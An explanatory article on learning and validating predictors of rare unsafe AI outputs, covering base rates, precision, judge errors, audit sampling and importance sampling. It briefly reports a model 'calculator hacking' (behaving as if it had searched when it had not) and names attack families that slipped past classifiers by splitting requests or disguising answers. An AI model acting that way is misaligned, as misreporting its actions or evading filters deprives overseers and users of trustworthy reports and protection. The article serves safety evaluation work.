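# Learned predictors of rare unsafe AI outputs: training them on skewed data and validating them as safety filters

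## What a failure predictor does and why rare failures are hard to predict

A failure predictor is a learned model that takes a case and returns a score for how likely that case is to be unsafe. The case can be a user's prompt, a chatbot's answer, or the starting position of a simulated robot. The developer writes down beforehand what counts as unsafe, such as instructions for making a nerve agent or any collision between a simulated car and a wall. An output that meets this definition is a positive, and every other output is a negative. For an agent that acts over many steps, the whole run counts as one output.

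Running the system and checking what happens would settle any single case. Developers turn to predictors because that check is often slow or expensive, and because it comes too late once a chatbot's answer has reached a user. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, gave the idea a precise form for simulated agents. They wrote x for the starting conditions of a run, Z for all the randomness that the tester neither sees nor controls, and c(x, Z) for an indicator that equals 1 when the run ends in catastrophe. The ideal predictor is then

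f*(x) = P(c(x, Z) = 1),

the probability that a run starting from x fails. A learned predictor f approximates f*, and it is only worth having if computing f(x) costs next to nothing compared with running the agent.

### Three uses, and what a mistake costs in each

Testers can use the score to choose which cases to run. Uesato and colleagues drew a batch of random starting conditions, ran the agent only on the one with the highest score, and repeated this until the agent failed. For an agent that had to keep a simulated humanoid standing, this search found a fall after a median of 33 runs, compared with about 110,000 for random starts. The speedup in time was smaller, about 61-fold, because the predictor took 70 minutes to train.

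A predictor in this role is a surrogate model, a stand-in that takes fewer resources to run than the real system or simulator. *INDAGO*, a testing framework by Biagiola and Tonella, learns a surrogate from an agent's training logs and searches for test environments with a high predicted chance of failure. *The Pursuit of Diversity* (2025) builds on it with a second objective, variety in the test inputs, so that the search covers more of the conditions the agent will meet. *DreamTest* (2026) replaces the single score with a learned model of how the environment changes from step to step, and runs whole episodes inside that model before any simulator run.

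The same score can speed up an estimate of how often a system fails. Counting failures among deliberately hard cases would give far too high a rate, so the tester uses importance sampling, which draws likely failures more often and then weights each result back to its true frequency. In Uesato and colleagues' humanoid experiment, landing within a factor of three of the true failure rate 95% of the time took 15,000 runs with the predictor and 510,000 without it. However, *Coverage Aware Active Evaluation for Failure Discovery with Paired Systems* (2026) points out that sampling schemes built to estimate an overall rate are inefficient at finding rare failures, while a search that selects only for high scores may keep finding the same failure.

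A developer can use the predictor as a safety filter by setting a threshold on its score at run time and either blocking every output above it or escalating that output to a stricter check. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes a filter that guards against requests for help with weapons of mass destruction. A probe that uses little compute screens all traffic using the language model's internal activations and passes suspicious exchanges to a stronger ensemble, which makes the final decision.

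The harm from an inaccurate score depends on how the predictor is used. In testing, a false alarm wastes one run. Scoring a real failure too low is worse because the failure may stay undiscovered, but random testing was seldom any better. For a 95% chance of seeing a single fall, random testing of the humanoid would have needed over 300,000 runs, more than the agent's entire training.

In rate estimation, the weights keep the estimate correct on average as long as every case that can fail has a score above zero. A single estimate can still be far off. If the predictor gives a low score to a region where the agent fails, the sampler rarely draws cases from that region, and any failure it does find there gets a very large weight. Most estimates are then too low, and an occasional one is far too high.

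A further problem with language models is that no simulator flags their failures, so estimates of how often they fail usually rely on a judge, a language model that labels outputs as safe or unsafe. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues replayed old ChatGPT conversations with an unreleased model and had a judge count the misbehaviour. The forecasts were mostly decent, and OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) puts the median error at a factor of 1.5. But for "calculator hacking", where the model uses its browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search, the forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 turns, about 21 times lower than the 35.2 observed after release. Williams and colleagues attribute most of that gap to differences between the simulated and the real environment,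 and the judge may not have contributed to it.

When a filter misses an unsafe output, the output reaches the user, and quite possibly nobody ever learns of the mistake. False alarms also affect users. *Reasoning's Razor* (2025) gives the example of a text classifier that wrongly flags 10% of harmless queries, which spoils the service for millions of users, and concludes that filters often have to keep the false alarm rate below 1%.

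### One million outputs

Suppose a system produces 1,000,000 outputs, of which 100 are unsafe. The base rate, meaning the share of all outputs in actual use that are unsafe, is 0.01%. Safety teams do work at this order of magnitude. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that 0.01% of messages on ChatGPT show possible signs of psychosis or mania. (That figure counts sensitive messages. The share of unsafe answers would be lower still if the model handles most of them well.)

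Suppose a filter flags 90 of the 100 unsafe outputs. Its recall, the share of unsafe outputs it flags, is 90%, and its miss rate is the remaining 10%. If its false positive rate, the share of safe outputs it flags, is 1%, it also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 safe outputs. Its precision, the share of flagged outputs that are unsafe, is then 90 out of 10,089, or 0.9%.

| Filter | Unsafe outputs flagged | Unsafe outputs missed | Safe outputs flagged | Precision | Accuracy |
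|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never flags anything | 0 | 100 | 0 | undefined | 99.99% |
| 90% recall, 1% false positive rate | 90 | 10 | 9,999 | 0.9% | 99.00% |
| 90% recall, 0.05% false positive rate | 90 | 10 | about 500 | about 15% | 99.95% |

The last column shows why accuracy, the share of all outputs that the filter classifies correctly, is close to useless here. A filter that never flags anything classifies all 999,900 safe outputs correctly, so its accuracy is 99.99%, higher than that of both filters that catch any unsafe outputs. Accuracy can also mislead developers who are comparing real systems. *Reasoning's Razor* tested safety classifiers with and without a step of written reasoning before the verdict. Reasoning raised overall accuracy, but it cut one fine-tuned classifier's recall from 40.0% to 13.8% at a false positive rate of 1%.

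Recall and the false positive rate both depend on the threshold, the score above which the filter flags an output. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but causes the filter to miss more unsafe outputs. Recall is therefore hard to interpret without the false positive rate at the same threshold. Metrics that summarize performance across all thresholds, such as AUROC and AUPRC, also have problems when positives are rare.

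### Precision from Bayes' rule

Precision follows from the other quantities by Bayes' rule, which turns "how often does the filter flag unsafe outputs?" into "how often is a flagged output unsafe?" Write r for recall, q for the false positive rate and π for the base rate. A random output is both unsafe and flagged with probability rπ, and both safe and flagged with probability q(1 − π). Flagged outputs are the two groups together, so

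precision = rπ / (rπ + q(1 − π)).

For the first filter this gives 0.00009 / (0.00009 + 0.009999), or 0.9% again. The formula is easier to reason about as odds. The odds that a flagged output is unsafe equal r/q times the odds before it was flagged, π/(1 − π). A recall of 90% with a false positive rate of 1% multiplies the odds by 90. That is strong evidence, but it only raises the odds from 1 to 9,999 to about 1 to 111.

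*Reasoning-Enhanced Rare-Event Prediction with Balanced Outcome Correction* (2026) states the general result that if recall and the false positive rate stay fixed, precision approaches zero as the base rate shrinks. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) works through a hypothetical defence with the same 90% recall and 1% false positive rate as the running example, across 100,000 interactions. Its precision is 47.6% when 1% of the interactions are attacks and 8.3% when 0.1% are. The running example is the next step down in base rate. Developers rarely know their base rate exactly, so the same paper recommends reporting precision over a plausible range of base rates. That seems right, because precision measured on a test set that is half unsafe is almost no guide to precision in deployment.

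A detector's precision can be low even when unsafe cases are not very rare. *PreAct-Bench* (2026) tests whether a monitor can predict from the innocent-looking early steps of an agent's plan that it will end in an unethical act. It assumes a base rate of 8%, taken from the share of malicious queries in chatbot traffic. At that rate, a detector that correctly classifies 90% of safe cases and 90% of unsafe ones would be right in only 44% of its alarms. The benchmark requires a miss rate of at most 25% and a precision of at least 70%, and no monitor it evaluated met both requirements. GPT-5.4 raised no false alarms but missed 31% of the unethical plans. Gemma3-27B missed only 14%, but about two thirds of its alarms were false.

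When one output in 10,000 is unsafe and recall is 90%, the false positive rate must fall to about 0.009%, or 90 false alarms among 999,900 safe outputs, before half the alarms are correct. The best figures from deployment are still higher than that, though they have fallen considerably. Anthropic reports that its first classifiers added 0.38 percentage points to the refusal rate on harmless queries, and that the successor refused 0.05% of them over a month of traffic. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), the technical paper on that successor, also gives 0.05% for production traffic. In the running example, the change from 0.38% to 0.05% raises precision from about 2% to about 15%, assuming 90% recall, which is not a measurement of Anthropic's system.

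Whether 15% precision is good enough depends on what happens to flagged outputs. If people review them, they would read 590 outputs to find 90 unsafe ones, which may well be worth their time. If the filter blocks them automatically, users lose one safe answer in 2,000, and most will never notice. Precision therefore matters most to whoever handles the flags, while ordinary users are affected by the false positive rate. If someone used the first filter to estimate the failure rate, by taking the share of outputs it flags, they would report about 1% when the true rate is 0.01%.

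Calibration is agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. If a predictor is calibrated, about a fifth of the outputs it scores at 0.2 should turn out to be unsafe. Suppose the first filter had given each of its 10,089 flagged outputs a score of 0.9. Calibration would require about 9,080 of them to be unsafe, but only 90 are. Such a predictor might still rank outputs well, which is enough for some purposes. Uesato and colleagues show that multiplying every score by the same constant doesn't change their search or their risk estimates. But calibration matters a great deal to anyone who reads 0.9 as a nine-in-ten chance of harm. Most of the language models tested in *PreAct-Bench* gave likelihoods bunched at the extremes, whereas human ratings were spread almost evenly. This is some reason to worry about the models' calibration, but it is only indirect evidence because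 the comparison is with people's opinions rather than observed frequencies.

### Too few, too skewed, or too unfamiliar

People often say that rare failures are hard to predict because "the data are imbalanced". That runs together three difficulties with different remedies.

The plainest difficulty is that there are too few unsafe examples in absolute number. A random sample of 1,000 outputs from the running example has less than a 10% chance of containing even one unsafe output, and it takes about 30,000 to make that chance 95%. After 300,000 training runs, the humanoid agent fell once in 110,000 runs, so a test as long as the entire training would have produced about three falls, far too few to learn from. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the same gap for language models, where evaluation sets hold hundreds to thousands of queries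 while deployed models process billions a day. More data of the same sort does solve the problem. Ten million outputs would contain about 1,000 unsafe ones, and a hundred million about 10,000. But producing all those outputs and finding the unsafe ones among them is expensive.

The skewed ratio is a separate problem, and more data of the same sort doesn't change it. A hundred million outputs would still contain 9,999 safe ones for every unsafe one. During training, the skew pushes a model towards never flagging anything, which developers can counter by reweighting or resampling. Discarding safe examples until the two classes were equal would fix the training ratio, but it would add no unsafe examples to learn from. None of these methods changes the ratio in deployment, which is the one used in Bayes' rule to calculate precision. Even with unlimited training examples, a filter with 90% recall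 and a 1% false positive rate would still have a precision of 0.9%, so more examples help only if they produce a better predictor.

Some unsafe outputs are of a kind that the training data never contained. A larger sample will eventually include some of them, but only if the source of the data can produce them. Anthropic's first classifiers did well against the attacks their developers knew about, but later testing found two families of attack that got through. Some split a harmful request into harmless-looking pieces, and others had the model disguise its answer. Uesato and colleagues train their predictor mostly on earlier, weaker versions of the agent, and they acknowledge that it will not be enough if the final agent fails in ways that look nothing like the earlier failures.

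*PreAct-Bench* tested three sizes of Qwen3Guard, a family of models built to recognise unsafe content, on plans whose visible steps all look innocent. The models' F1 scores (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) were between 0.18 and 0.26, compared with 0.91 for human annotators. The benchmark pairs every unethical plan with an ethical one, so a monitor that flagged everything would score 0.67. Presumably, the models' training data contained plenty of unsafe text but very little of this sort.

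Developers also cannot list every kind of failure in advance. *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (2025), a study of robot controllers, calls such a list practically infeasible and instead tests detectors that learn without any failure examples. Detectors that do need examples must get the missing kinds from another source, such as a weaker system, a simulator or a person trying to break the model, and each source produces different kinds of failure.

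## Labelling logged outputs when nearly all of them are safe

If a developer's system is already in use, the obvious way to get training examples is to label its logged outputs. The developer must first decide whether the label records a harmful request from the user, a harmful response from the model, or harm to somebody afterwards. One often occurs without the others, so a predictor trained on one may predict the others poorly.

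### Request, response or consequence

Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation*, compared the harmfulness of prompts with that of the responses they received. They gave about 6,000 prompts from four public collections to seven open-weight models and used Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite to judge whether each response complied with a malicious intent. It labelled 1,535 of the 41,944 prompt-response pairs (3.66%) as harmful, although the collections had marked 53% of the prompts as malicious. The prompt and response labels agreed on only 50.46% of pairs, and at least 93% of the responses to prompts marked malicious were judged safe.

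The exact figure depends heavily on the mix of prompts. Roughly five sixths of the malicious prompts came from two collections of prompt injections, which are texts written to override a model's instructions. An injection doesn't have to contain a dangerous request.

Whether a prompt causes a harmful response depends on the model. Of the 6,000 prompts, 509 made at least one of the seven models respond harmfully, but only 18 made all seven do so, and 159 affected a single model. A label attached only to the prompt cannot record these differences. Labels from one model's log also probably become less useful when the developer replaces the model, although related models share some failures. For example, 43 prompts drew harmful responses from all three Gemma models and no others.

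The label for an output filter should therefore describe the response, while the label for an agent has to cover the whole run. In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) studied their company's food-ordering agent. In one test conversation, the customer mentions a dairy allergy and then tells the agent to confirm the order. Whether confirming is a failure depends on what is already in the cart, which the final reply may not mention. Public datasets also differ in what they label. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) combines seven safety benchmarks, some of which label a prompt while others label a prompt-response pair, a dialogue or a described action. A developer who pools such datasets for training mixes several prediction targets.

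An output's consequences matter most, but a chat log rarely shows what the user went on to do. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) searched 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations for exchanges that could distort a user's beliefs, values or actions, and for this reason they mainly labelled the potential for distortion. They found severe potential for distorted beliefs in 0.076% of conversations, and signs that a user had actually adopted a distorted belief in 0.048%. They think the second figure is probably an underestimate, because users who come to regret following the model's advice may never return to say so.

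### How far the labellers agree

Mishra and colleagues had two people label 1,050 of their pairs, 150 from each model, and compared them with the judge.

| Labellers | Same label | Cohen's kappa | PABAK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator A and annotator B | 92.57% | 0.664 | 0.851 |
| Annotator A and the judge | 95.43% | 0.825 | 0.909 |
| Annotator B and the judge | 92.57% | 0.667 | 0.851 |

Cohen's kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce. If A is the observed agreement and C is the agreement expected by chance, then

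kappa = (A − C) / (1 − C).

Annotator A marked 161 pairs as harmful and annotator B marked 103. Two people assigning labels at random at those rates would still agree on 77.9% of pairs, because both would call most of them safe. The annotators agreed on 92.57%, which is 14.7 of the possible 22.1 percentage points above chance, so kappa is 0.66. PABAK, a version of kappa adjusted for prevalence and bias, sets chance agreement at 50% however common each label is, so the same 92.57% gives 0.85.

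Kappa can fall a long way as positives get rarer. Suppose two people label 1,000 outputs, each flags 10 as unsafe, and they have 5 flagged outputs in common. They agree on 99% of outputs, but they would agree on 98.02% by chance, so kappa is about 0.49.

Mishra and colleagues consider an adjusted measure more appropriate for skewed labels, but the lower number seems more informative for training a failure predictor. Their published counts imply that both annotators marked 93 pairs as harmful and that at least one marked 171. So they agreed on about 54% of the pairs that either considered harmful, and the high overall agreement comes mostly from easy safe cases. The judge agreed with annotator A more closely than annotator B did, which suggests that much of the disagreement comes from the definition of harm and that a better judge alone won't remove it.

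### Judge errors at a low base rate

In the running example, 100 of 1,000,000 outputs are unsafe. A judge that catches 95% of the unsafe outputs and wrongly flags 0.5% of the safe ones would produce 95 correct "unsafe" labels and about 5,000 false ones. Although 99.5% of all its labels would be correct, 98% of its "unsafe" labels would be wrong. A predictor trained on these labels would mostly learn to reproduce the judge's false alarms. The five unsafe outputs that the judge labelled safe would harm training much less, because they would be mixed with nearly 995,000 correctly labelled safe outputs.

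Lin, Krever and colleagues argue against relying on a single mislabel rate in *Not All Mislabels Are Equal* (2026). Their data are wildlife records from Kenya, where mislabelling a cow as a lion adds a rare species that isn't there. Expert corrections cut the measured diversity score from 8.16 to 4.94. They recommend a full table of submitted labels against verified ones. For safety data, this means tracking recall and the false positive rate separately.

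A false positive rate of 0.5% is also optimistic. *AICompanionBench* (2026) tested 20 model configurations as judges of conversations with AI companions and reports false positive rates from 3% to 90%, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 at 9% and GPT-5.4 at 26%. Rates in deployment may be much lower, since ordinary traffic presumably contains more easy cases than a benchmark does. But the judge would still have to be far more accurate to be safe to use unchecked at a base rate of 0.01%. Judges also differ in the kinds of errors they make. Among the models Hu compared, Llama-3.1-8B flagged 85% of benign items, while OLMo-2-7B missed 54% of harmful ones.

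*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam et al., 2026) describes how Pinterest tunes its LLM judge's prompts to minimise false positives while keeping recall above a set level. Pinterest does this because, when violations are rare, false positives can inflate the measured rate many times over, while low recall can only hide the few violations that exist.

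### Correcting the observed rate

If the aim is only to estimate how often outputs are unsafe, it may be possible to leave the individual labels alone and correct the total. Write p for the share of outputs that the judge flags. With r for recall, q for the false positive rate and π for the base rate, as before, p = rπ + q(1 − π). Solving for π gives

π = (p − q) / (r − q).

This is the Rogan-Gladen correction, from a 1978 paper on screening tests. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language models acting as judges. In the running example, p is 0.50945% and the formula returns the correct value, 0.01%.

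The trouble is that nobody knows r and q exactly. They have to estimate both from outputs that people have labelled. Lee and colleagues give the approximate variance of the corrected rate as

[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − π)² q(1 − q)/m₀ + π² r(1 − r)/m₁] / (r − q)²,

where n is the number of outputs the judge has labelled, m₀ is the number of safe outputs that people have checked, and m₁ is the number of unsafe ones. When π is tiny, the term with r almost vanishes and uncertainty about q matters far more.

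If people check 10,000 safe outputs, the corrected rate has a standard error of about 0.075 percentage points, more than seven times the base rate, and almost half of such estimates would be negative. Reducing the standard error to half the base rate would require checking more than two million safe outputs, over twice the size of the log. The estimate would still be imprecise even if q were known exactly. If the judge's errors are independent, the number of false flags varies by about 70 between logs of this size, while the log contains only 100 unsafe outputs.

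The correction is much more stable when the observed rate is well above q. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) uses it to estimate how often reviewers of scientific papers make the same criticism, with a judge whose false positive rate is 3.2%. The correction changed raw rates of around 20% by less than one percentage point. With the same error rates, a raw rate of 5% would imply a true rate of about 2.1%, less than half the raw rate.

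The correction's accuracy also depends on whether the judge's error rates stay the same from one model to the next. Lee and colleagues show that the correction remains valid when the data changes, provided that the judge's errors depend only on whether an answer is truly correct. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found that this assumption can fail badly. For one judge marking biology answers, r − q was 0.09 on answers from Gemma 3 and 0.38 on answers from Qwen 2.5. Dividing by 0.09 magnifies any error in q about elevenfold. In some of Fiedler's simulations, the corrected comparison between models was worse than the raw one. Collecting new human labels for each model would avoid the assumption but cost more.

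Fiedler's simulations favour an alternative called PPI++, which starts from the unsafe rate in a human-labelled sample and adjusts it by how much the judge's flag rate differs between that sample and the full log. This estimate is more stable when the judge is weak. But a random sample of 10,000 outputs from the running example would contain about one unsafe output, too few to estimate the starting rate reliably. *AuAu* (2026), a benchmark of authoritarian tendencies in language models, includes this kind of uncertainty in its intervals by resampling the human-labelled data together with the test data.

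Dobi and colleagues apply the correction when q exceeds roughly a tenth of the measured rate. In the running example, q is 98% of the measured rate, so the correction is badly needed but too noisy to use. The only solution is to reduce the number of false positives.

### Reviewing flagged outputs a second time

The usual way to remove safe outputs from the flagged set is a second review by people or a stronger judge. In the running example, the reviewer would read about 5,095 flagged outputs instead of a million. A perfect reviewer would keep the 95 unsafe ones and discard the rest. Real reviewers will do worse, partly because the safe outputs that a judge flags are unusually hard to classify. Dobi and colleagues report that Pinterest's experts typically find borderline material among the false positives. If the reviewer wrongly confirmed 2% of the 5,000 safe outputs as unsafe, the "unsafe"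 set would contain 100 safe outputs, slightly more than the 95 real failures.

The reviewer never sees the five unsafe outputs that the judge missed, so even a careful review cannot recover them or provide evidence that they exist.

Zhang, Wang and Lei's ordering agent is an extreme case. People found 23 distinct defects in 100 test conversations, but an automated gate flagged none of the conversations, so there was nothing to send for review. The Rogan-Gladen correction fails too, because r and q are both zero for a gate that never flags anything, and the formula then divides zero by zero.

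In a set of 220 conversations, the underlying judge wrote a note about a suspected bug in 125. Of these notes, 114 concerned order confirmation or the contents of the cart. The judge scored 113 of those under "brand voice" because its rubric had no category for such failures. The gate checked only for crashes and a few fixed conditions, so the notes had no effect. Zhang and colleagues studied a single product, but other developers could easily make the same mistake. Developers should derive the judge's categories from the definition of failure and keep its notes as well as its final labels.

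To find out what a judge misses, people have to read outputs that it did not flag. *Behavioral Transfer in AI Agents* (2026) tested a classifier for posts in which AI agents disclose information about their owners, by having people read both flagged and unflagged posts. Among the flagged posts they checked, 12.0% of the high-confidence flags and 41.1% of the medium-confidence flags were wrong. They also read 361 unflagged posts and found 6 disclosures, or 1.7%. The paper calls this a false negative rate, but that term normally means the share of all disclosures that the classifier missed, which can be much higher. Suppose the classifier flagged 5,000 of 100,000 posts, and 4,000 of those flags were correct. If 1.7% of the other 95,000 posts contained disclosures, the classifier would have missed about 1,600 of 5,600 disclosures, or 29%.

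Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Simulations*, audited 20,000 conversations with Ash, a mental-health chatbot made by the company where most of them work. A judge flagged 800 for possible signs of suicide risk or self-injury. An existing classifier had already detected 456 of these, and clinicians read the other 344. They confirmed 80 and found 3 in which the chatbot had offered no crisis resources. To check the judge, clinicians labelled 600 randomly chosen conversations without seeing its verdicts. Six contained real signs of risk, and the judge had flagged all six. With so few cases, the 95% interval for recall runs from 54% to 100%, so the judge could still be missing almost half of the conversations that contain real signs of risk.

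### What a log leaves out

*Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026), a study of heart disease prediction, describes the general problem of selective labels, where an earlier decision determines which cases get a label. Doctors order a definitive test mainly for patients who already look ill, so a model trained on tested patients may do poorly on everyone else. Medical researchers have long called the resulting error in measured accuracy verification bias.

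Safety logs have the same problem when people review only the outputs that a judge flagged. Every known unsafe output is then one the judge caught, so its recall appears to be 100% however many it missed. A new predictor trained on those labels learns to miss the same kinds of unsafe output, and a test set drawn from the same labels counts those misses as correct. An initial screening step can have this effect too. Sharma and colleagues used a smaller model to discard irrelevant conversations. It kept almost 90% of those with any moderate or severe sign of trouble, and their main classifier never received the rest.

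An earlier filter changes the log in another way. If it blocked 90 of 100 unsafe outputs and the log contains only what users received, the 10 that remain are all of a kind the filter fails to catch. They are useful for training a second filter to run behind the first, but not for training a replacement, which would also have to stop outputs like the 90 missing from the log. If the earlier filter blocks prompts, the model never generates the responses, and Mishra and colleagues' results suggest that most of them would have been safe. Developers can limit the problem by logging blocked outputs. They can also generate responses to a random fraction of blocked prompts and withhold those responses from users.

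Near-duplicates can also distort measured recall. Suppose one user sends the same jailbreak 60 times with small changes, producing 60 of the 100 unsafe outputs. The log then has at most 41 distinct failures, and a filter that recognises only that jailbreak scores 60% recall. All 60 outputs belong in an estimate of how often unsafe outputs occur, because they all happened. But they shouldn't count as 60 independent examples when assessing how much the predictor has learned or how precise its measured recall is.

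### Audit samples and splits

The main protection against selective labels is a random audit sample drawn from all outputs, regardless of their score. It's best to start the audit before the first filter goes live, since nobody can later reconstruct what that filter removed. The audit is a poor source of training examples, because reviewing 3,000 random outputs a week for a year would turn up about 16 unsafe ones at a base rate of 0.01%. It is valuable because it includes outputs the judge considered safe. *Towards Autopilot Labeling for Short Video Content Governance* (2026) describes a modest version in production, where people label the uncertain videos and quality checks cover automatically accepted labels at the same rate as human ones.

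An audit can also use importance sampling, which selects riskier outputs more often, if the developer records each output's chance of selection. An output with a 1 in 100 chance of review then counts as 100 outputs. Pinterest is more likely to select content that gets a higher risk score from the models that enforce its policies, but it uses a small constant so that even the lowest-scoring content can be selected. This raised the share of violations in the sample by a factor of 6 to 11. In a simulation with a badly outdated risk score, the estimate stayed unbiased, but its interval widened by 63%.

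Lin and colleagues apply the same principle, choosing each record to audit based on what reviewers have found so far. Their method needed a median of 603 audits to estimate a mislabel rate to within two percentage points, while an earlier method with similar guarantees needed 4,021. That precision is still far too coarse for the running example, where measuring recall requires sampling designs built for that purpose.

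In Mishra and colleagues' audit, the harmful rate estimated from the same labels depends heavily on how the pairs were selected. The paper describes the selection only as 150 pairs per model. The judge had marked 163 of the 1,050 audited pairs as harmful, whereas a simple random sample of the corpus would contain about 38 such pairs. If the judge's error rates in the audit hold for the whole corpus, the Rogan-Gladen correction puts the true harmful rate at 1.0% using annotator A's labels and at an impossible −4.3% using annotator B's. If the audit instead deliberately oversampled pairs the judge had flagged, and chose at random within the flagged and unflagged groups, weighting each group by its share of the corpus gives 5.6% and 3.1%.

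The developer then has to divide the labelled data into training and test sets. A random split by output would put copies of the same jailbreak in both sets, and the predictor could score well by memorising it. Mishra and colleagues kept all seven responses to a prompt in the same set. This mattered because their 1,535 harmful pairs came from only 509 prompts, about three each. Splitting by exact prompt can still put two wordings of the same request in different sets, so a log with many near-duplicates also needs grouping by similarity.

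When logged conversations are split into training and test sets, all turns of a conversation should go in the same set, and so should all conversations from one user, who may return to the same topic or trick for weeks. The test set should also come from a later period than the training set, because users' habits, the model and the safety definition all change. A strict split also drops any test user who appears in the training set. This can leave very few unsafe test cases, especially if a few persistent users produced most of them. The measured recall will then be uncertain, and probably lower than with a random split, but it will be closer to the predictor's recall on new users.

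## Finding enough failures: simulators, weaker systems and synthetic examples

Random review of a log finds very few unsafe outputs, so a developer who wants hundreds of them as training examples needs other sources. For simulated agents, the usual sources are earlier versions of the agent, which fail more often, and searches through a simulator. For language models, the usual sources are unsafe text written for the purpose and models with fewer safeguards. The main weakness of all these sources is that they replace the final system in ordinary use with something else, which is also why they yield more failures.

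### Learning from weaker versions of an agent

An agent fails often at the start of training and rarely at the end, so Uesato and colleagues trained their predictor using failures from earlier in training. For each training episode, they had the starting conditions x, the outcome, and a description θ of the agent, which recorded how far training had progressed and, where it applied, how much random noise the agent was adding to its actions to explore. A neural network learned to predict failure from x and θ. This needed no extra runs because the records already existed. They discarded the earliest episodes, when the agent fails very frequently, and kept the last 150,000 for a simulated driving agent and the last 200,000 for the humanoid.

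They explain why this can work with a simplified example. Suppose the true failure probability splits into two factors,

f*(x, θ) = g(x)h(θ),

where g describes how hazardous a start is and h how fragile the agent is. If one agent is r times as fragile as another, it fails r times as often over the same number of runs, and the predictor learns g about r times as fast. The finished humanoid fell once in 110,000 episodes, so 200,000 episodes with it would contain about two falls. An earlier version that fell once in 1,100 episodes would supply about 180.

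The predictor will probably still get h wrong for the finished agent, which rarely fails. But if its value for h is ten times too high, every start's score is also ten times too high. This affects neither the search nor the rate estimate, because both depend only on the ratios between scores. Errors in the relative values of f therefore matter more than errors in its overall scale. However, real failure probabilities don't factorise exactly. A start that is hazardous for a weak agent may be easy for a good one, and then the ratios are wrong too.

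For the humanoid, Uesato and colleagues used a network that finds the 32 most similar starts in the training data and computes a weighted share of those that ended in a fall. When none of the 32 is close, the score moves towards one half, far above the agent's overall fall rate of one in 110,000 runs. The tester therefore runs unfamiliar starts instead of assuming they are safe.

### Why the square root of the score

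To estimate a failure rate, the tester needs to decide how much more often to run the hazardous starts. Write u(x) for the density of starts in ordinary use, s(x) for the density the tester samples from, and π for the agent's overall failure rate. Each run produces the value

U = C · u(x)/s(x),

where C is 1 if the agent fails and 0 otherwise. The expected value of U is ∫ u(x)f*(x)dx = π for any s that gives every possible failure some chance of selection. The choice of s affects only the variance, E[U²] − π². Since C² = C,

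E[U²] = ∫ u(x)² f*(x)/s(x) dx.

The Cauchy-Schwarz inequality gives a lower bound on this integral:

∫ u(x)² f*(x)/s(x) dx ≥ (∫ u(x)√f*(x) dx)².

The two sides are equal when s(x) is proportional to u(x)√f*(x), so that is the best sampling density. The square root makes sense because the outcome of a run with a small failure probability f has a standard deviation of about √f, and the tester should concentrate runs where outcomes vary most.

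To sample from this density, the tester draws an ordinary start, keeps it with probability √f(x), and runs the agent only on the starts kept. The tester then weights each failure by 1/√f(x), averages over all the runs, and multiplies the result by the mean of √f over a very large number of ordinary starts. Computing that mean requires only the predictor.

Suppose 1% of starts are hazardous and fail with probability 0.01, while the other 99% fail with probability 0.000001. The overall failure rate is about 0.000101, or one in 9,900. The square roots of the two failure probabilities are 0.1 and 0.001, so the hazardous starts get a total weight of 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001 and the safer ones 0.99 × 0.001 = 0.00099. About half the runs therefore go to the hazardous 1% of starts. The table gives the number of runs needed for a standard error of 10% of the true rate.

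| How the tester samples | Share of runs on hazardous starts | Runs needed |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary starts | 1% | 990,000 |
| In proportion to √f | 50% | 39,000 |
| In proportion to f | 99% | 990,000 |
| In proportion to √f, with half the hazardous starts scored as safe | 34% | 755,000 |

Sampling by √f needs about 26 times fewer runs than ordinary testing, while sampling by f has exactly the same variance as ordinary testing. Sampling by f sends so few runs to the safer starts that a failure there appears about once in 100 million runs, and that failure is then weighted 10,000 times as heavily as one from a hazardous start. Until one appears, the estimate looks precise but is about 1% too low. The error would be larger if the safer starts accounted for more of the failures. If every start either always fails or never fails, f and √f are equal, so the two sampling methods are the same.

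In the last row, the predictor recognises only half the hazardous starts and scores the others at 0.000001, which removes almost all of the saving. With 10,000 runs, about seven in ten estimates would include no failure from the starts it missed and would be near half the true failure rate. A single failure from those starts would raise the estimate to about twice the true rate. Uesato and colleagues suggest adjusting the exponent, using a value below one half if the predictor scores failures too low, so that more runs go to low-scoring starts.

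### What the method achieved, and a re-test

The 2018 results cover five agents in each of two simulators. The search figures below are medians, with the values for the lowest and highest agents in brackets.

| Task | Random testing | With the predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Runs to find a driving failure | 1,000 (200 to 2,700) | 5 (3 to 11) |
| Runs to find a humanoid failure | 110,000 (60,000 to 180,000) | 33 (19 to 56) |
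| Runs to estimate the driving failure rate | 11,000 | 750 |
| Runs to estimate the humanoid failure rate | 510,000 | 15,000 |

The estimates had to fall within a factor of three of the true rate 95% of the time. The predictor reduced testing much less for estimation than for search, because a search can stop at one failure while an estimate has to account for all of them. Uesato and colleagues argue that the estimator's accuracy also shows that the predictor covered the different failures well. That seems right for these two simulators, where they measured the true rates with 5 million driving runs and 20 million humanoid runs. A developer whose system is too expensive to run that many times can't check the estimate this way. As a safeguard, Uesato and colleagues suggest also running random tests and using the estimate from those tests if they find at least several failures. This at most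 doubles the amount of testing.

A simpler alternative is to rerun the starting conditions from which the agent failed during training. On the humanoid, this took a median of 10,000 runs to find a failure, about a tenth as many as random testing needed. But one of the five agents no longer failed from any of its old starting conditions, although it still failed from others.

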